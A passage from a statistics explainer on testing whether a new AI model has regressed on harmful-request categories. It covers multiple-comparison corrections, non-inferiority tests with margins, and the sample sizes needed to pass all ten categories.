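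Neither kind of correction helps show that a new model has not become worse in some way that affects safety. Suppose the ten p-values at the start came from tests for a drop in the new model's performance on ten categories of harmful requests. Uncorrected tests give seven warnings, Benjamini–Hochberg five and Holm two. The correction makes the new model look safer without any new evidence about it. When missing a real problem is worse than investigating a false alarm, the team should investigate all seven warnings.

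The lack of a warning in a category does not show that a cheaper setup performs as well there. Leelar and colleagues did not set an equivalence margin in advance, and they call for equivalence or non-inferiority tests before anyone switches to a cheaper setup based on their results.

To show that there is no relevant drop, the team has to run a non-inferiority test in each category, with a margin based on the harm that a drop would cause. If it releases the model only when all ten categories pass, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. A model with an unacceptable drop in one category can be released only if that category passes by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%. (If the team instead publishes a list of the categories that passed, it is making several separate claims and does need a correction.)

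Requiring a model to pass all ten tests means using more items in each category. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a model that is just as safe as the old one passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power in each category. With a margin of 2 points and 10% of the items discordant, that takes about 3,300 items per category instead of 1,500.
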